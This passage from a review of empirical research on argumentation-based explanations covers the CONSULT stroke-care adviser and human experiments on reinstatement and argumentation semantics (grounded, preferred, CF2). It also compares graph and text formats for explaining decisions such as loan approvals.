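The study tests arguments in which premises support a conclusion, but it doesn't test Dung's frameworks. The arguments don't attack each other, and no semantics is used to determine which of them to accept. A developer could add these features, for example by letting the exclusion argument attack an argument for epilepsy. Grounded semantics can show that every recorded objection to a diagnosis has an answer, but not how often such diagnoses turn out to be right, which is the information the doctors missed most. The developer would have to measure that separately and report it next to the argument.

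An earlier experiment came closer to testing formal argumentation. According to Liedeker and colleagues, Grando and colleagues used an ASPIC program to explain why patients had responded unexpectedly to treatment, then asked clinicians to compare its output with the output of a version that explained less. In some situations the clinicians preferred fewer explanations, and they preferred text to graphics.

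### An adviser for stroke patients

CONSULT, a system that helps stroke patients manage their own health, does use attacks and a semantics. Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues describe it in *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making*. The system combines readings from a blood pressure cuff, a heart rate monitor and an ECG patch with the patient's medical record, their preferences, a British guideline on high blood pressure and advice from the National Health Service website.

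The researchers wrote the guideline as rules. In one example, Jane is 60, has high blood pressure and has had a stroke. For people over 55, the rules suggest a calcium channel blocker, or a thiazide if they can't tolerate it. Jane's record shows that she can't tolerate calcium channel blockers, so the program builds an argument for a thiazide. Its premises are that the goal is to lower her blood pressure, that a thiazide is an available treatment, and that it serves this goal.

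Jane also has back pain, for which the rules offer ibuprofen and naproxen. Suppose the program treats the two as alternatives, so that the arguments for them attack each other. Grounded semantics would leave both undecided. If Jane prefers ibuprofen, CONSULT can use this to settle the matter by building a second graph, called a metalevel framework, whose arguments are statements about the first graph:

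1. Jane's preference becomes an argument. It attacks the statement that the naproxen argument defeats the ibuprofen argument.
2. Nothing attacks the preference, so that statement is out.
3. No other argument defeats the one for ibuprofen, so the program accepts the statement that it is justified.
4. The ibuprofen argument therefore defeats the naproxen argument, and the program rejects naproxen.

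This could solve a problem with the ASPIC+ explanations described earlier, where a ranking decided whether the bank refused a loan but did not appear in the graph. In CONSULT the preference is part of the graph, so an explanation can mention it, and a doctor who knows that ibuprofen is unsafe for Jane can attack it.

The published explanations are much simpler. When the program accepts an argument, it fills in a template written for that type of argument. For instance, if Jane's average systolic pressure is 142, the program reports that the value lies between 134 and 150 and therefore raises an amber flag. Nothing attacks the argument for this flag, so any semantics would accept it. A patient can easily check the reading against the limits, but the example doesn't show how CONSULT would explain a choice between conflicting treatments.

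The CONSULT pilot didn't test how people respond to argument-based explanations either. Balatsoukas, Kokciyan and colleagues describe it in *In the wild pilot usability assessment of a connected health system*. Six healthy volunteers, all students or staff at King's College London, used CONSULT for seven days. After a day of training, they spent three days with only a dashboard of their readings and three days with the dashboard and a chatbot that gave advice. The order varied between volunteers. The researchers logged what the volunteers used and interviewed them twice.

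The volunteers successfully collected and uploaded their data, and they liked seeing all their readings in one place. They used the system as much without the chatbot as with it. Several found the data hard to interpret, especially the ECG, and they wanted the chatbot to talk more like their own doctor. The researchers also list information overload among the most common problems. This feedback was useful for improving the app, but the pilot did not measure whether anyone understood why CONSULT made a recommendation or whether the advice was good.

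Kökciyan and colleagues planned two further studies, one with stroke patients and one in which a panel of general practitioners would judge the recommendations. *CONSULT User study version 1.0*, a Health Research Authority registry entry for a study with stroke survivors, lists its aim as exploring what influences people's acceptance of the system and engagement with it. Acceptance, like trust in the police tool, wouldn't show that people understood the explanations.

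### Confidence that only partly returns

In Dung's theory, an argument whose only attacker has been defeated is accepted just as fully as one that was never attacked. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people agree. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and gave them short arguments such as these:

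- A: The battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex's battery was changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery wasn't changed.

Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with A and B, and finally with all three. Average confidence across six sets of arguments was 5.9 at first, fell to 4.0 after the attack, and rose to 5.2 after the defence. The defence reinstated A, but participants regained only about 60 percent of the confidence they had lost.

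A separate check, in which another 18 people rated the conclusion of B with and without C, suggests one reason. Adding C lowered their confidence from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true", so they doubted the attacker, B, but didn't reject it. Dung's semantics has no category for an attacker that people half believe, whereas DF-QuAD, the formula used in ArgLLMs, lets a weakened attacker keep some of its force.

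The second experiment, with 47 people, compared this pattern with one in which two arguments attack B but also contradict each other, as in the loan example with two conflicting official files. Confidence in A recovered equally well in both patterns, whether or not participants preferred one of the conflicting arguments. Preferred semantics also accepts A in both patterns, whereas grounded semantics accepts it only in the first.

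Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the test with many more people in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. They recruited 130 people for each of three experiments and analysed responses from the 96 to 110 who finished each one. When participants saw the arguments one at a time, their confidence in A was 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after the defence. The gap was smaller than in Dubai but still statistically significant.

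Their other two experiments tested explanations for the gap. The first objection may make people think of others, or it may come as an unpleasant surprise after they have committed to a rating. Showing all three arguments at once should have helped if surprise were the cause, but the average was 5.12, about the same as before. In the third experiment, participants first read general versions of the arguments, such as that nobody can change a car's battery when the garage is closed. They gave higher ratings throughout, but their confidence didn't fully recover.

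Some researchers cite the original result to support gradual semantics that always rate an argument higher if it has no attackers. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think this is premature, partly because participants may have had a different graph in mind. A's premise that the battery isn't working is also a reason to reject B's conclusion, so the premise and B could attack each other. B and C could attack each other in the same way. Grounded semantics then leaves A undecided, so the theory would predict lower confidence in A.

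They also question whether such findings should change a theory of how people ought to reason. People are bad at judging probabilities, but that doesn't make probability theory wrong. For explanations, though, how people respond matters whether or not they are right, because the reader has to use the result.

### Readers who see a different graph

A study with more realistic material supports the idea that readers may have another graph in mind. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, showed people recruited online two dialogues about flu vaccines. In one, someone claims that hospital staff don't need flu shots because a mask is enough, and another person replies that the virus also spreads through touch. The researchers collected 40 usable responses to each dialogue from 69 people, after excluding about half of all entries, mostly because of language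 and attention checks.

At each of five stages, participants stated how much they agreed with each statement and why, and classified the links between statements as reasons for, reasons against, or related in some way they couldn't specify. The resulting graphs often differed from the ones the researchers had intended. Participants treated support as distinct from defence and expressed more degrees of agreement than "accepted", "rejected" and "undecided". They also relied on personal knowledge that they didn't always disclose. New, correct information did not necessarily change their minds.

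Polberg and Hunter call these results indicative because the study was exploratory, but they are still a warning for anyone who explains a real decision. A loan applicant knows far more about their own finances than a reader knows about Alex's car, and so has more reasons to see attacks that the bank's graph lacks. The bank may learn something if the applicant can add those attacks, but an applicant who can only read the graph will probably see a mismatch as an error in the bank's reasoning.

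### Which semantics matches people's answers?

In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) asked 130 students at the University of Luxembourg to draw the attacks between arguments before judging them. The students worked alone, discussed their answers in groups of three to five, and then answered alone again. They drew 64 percent of the attacks the researchers expected before the discussion and 80 percent after it. People without training in logic can therefore draw these graphs of attacks reasonably well, at least with help from others.

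The students then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The researchers compared these answers with the results of grounded semantics, preferred semantics and a less common rule called CF2. The three differ in how they treat arguments that attack each other in a circle. Suppose that three official records each discredit the next in a ring, and that each also refutes the entry showing the loan applicant out of work in March. Grounded and preferred semantics accept none of these arguments, so the case for the loan stays undecided.

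CF2 works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. At a ring, it selects as many arguments as it can without a conflict, even if they can't defend themselves, and deletes whatever they attack. Here it can select any one of the three records, and each choice removes the entry about March, so the case for the loan is always accepted.

*Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used more complex graphs. Its 61 participants, all students, imagined an island where some people lie about buried treasure. One islander might say that another is untrustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. Twelve graphs contained 60 such arguments. The students saw both the text and a drawing of the attacks, and discussed their answers in groups. The table shows how often each semantics correctly predicted an answer, compared with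 a third of the time for random guessing.

| Answers | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 students, before discussion | 44% | 58% | 60% |
| 130 students, after discussion | 49% | 68% | 72% |
| 61 students on the island task, after discussion | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| 27 of these students, who did not simply follow grounded semantics | 73% | 74% | 80% |

Grounded semantics did much better on the island task, but this is weak evidence that people reason that way. It leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so someone who marked every argument "undecided" would match it 80 percent of the time. Cramer and Guillaume think that, because the task was hard, many students marked an argument as undecided whenever they saw a reason for doubt.

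The last row of the table also calls for caution. The researchers selected those 27 students because their answers were mostly coherent and had departed from grounded semantics at least once, which was bound to lower the score for grounded semantics. In the 2022 study, CF2's lead over preferred semantics depends on a single set of arguments with a ring, which only 25 students judged.

This evidence alone doesn't justify a designer's switching to CF2. Cramer and Guillaume point out that CF2 can violate closure, one of the rationality postulates, in systems such as ASPIC+. In the island study, CF2 also matched the students' answers poorly on a ring of six arguments. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) propose a variant based partly on principles and partly on how people judged the arguments.

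A bank may have good reasons to keep grounded semantics, but it should expect some readers to disagree with the result. In the 2022 study, most students accepted an argument defended by two conflicting ones. A credit officer would probably also accept the argument defended by the two official files, and wonder why the program reports "undecided". The explanation should therefore state that the files contradict each other and that the bank's rule is not to rely on either until someone establishes which is right.

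### Showing a reader a defeated objection

Even the simplest reinstatement isn't obvious to everyone. In the 2022 study, 45 students judged sets of three arguments in which C attacks B and B attacks A. Before the discussion, "accept" was the most common answer for A, but the answers didn't differ significantly from an even split between "accept", "reject" and "undecided". Most loan applicants will read their explanation alone, so it should show the attack that defeated the objection and state explicitly that the objection failed and why.

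The applicant may still be less confident than if nobody had mentioned the objection. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a program trying to persuade people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. That would be bad advice for explanations, because if the bank leaves out the entry about March, the credit officer can't check whether the payroll file refutes it. Some loss of confidence may also be justified, since a payroll file can be wrong.

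Trust is therefore a poor measure of such an explanation. The tests of understanding suggested for the police tool would be a better measure, if testers planted a faulty attack between arguments instead of a wrong fact.

### Graphs against lists

Researchers could test whether argument graphs help by comparing them with a plain list of reasons and measuring how well people understand each. A similar experiment suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format they understand best. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) compared graphs, text and SHAP charts as explanations for recommendations. Users ranked the graph first 29 times out of 66, and most favoured it over the alternatives, but their objective understanding was significantly better with text. These graphs were not argumentation frameworks, so the result may not carry over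 to graphs of attacks between arguments.

*Graphionale* (2026) compares two ways of presenting a language model's reasons for an answer. The reasons were organised as an argument map and shown either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. Both versions had the same content, so any difference in users' responses would come from the presentation. The study looks at users' experience and decisions, but someone can make a good decision without being able to say which objection failed.

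Because the content is the same, this design also can't show whether including defeated objections helps. That would take at least three versions of an explanation: a list of the reasons for the decision, a text that adds the objections and the answers to them, and a graph of the same dispute. Comparing the first two would show whether the objections help, and comparing the last two would show whether drawing the dispute helps. The experiments described here on how people judge arguments didn't make this comparison. In the island study, for example, every student saw both the text and the graph.
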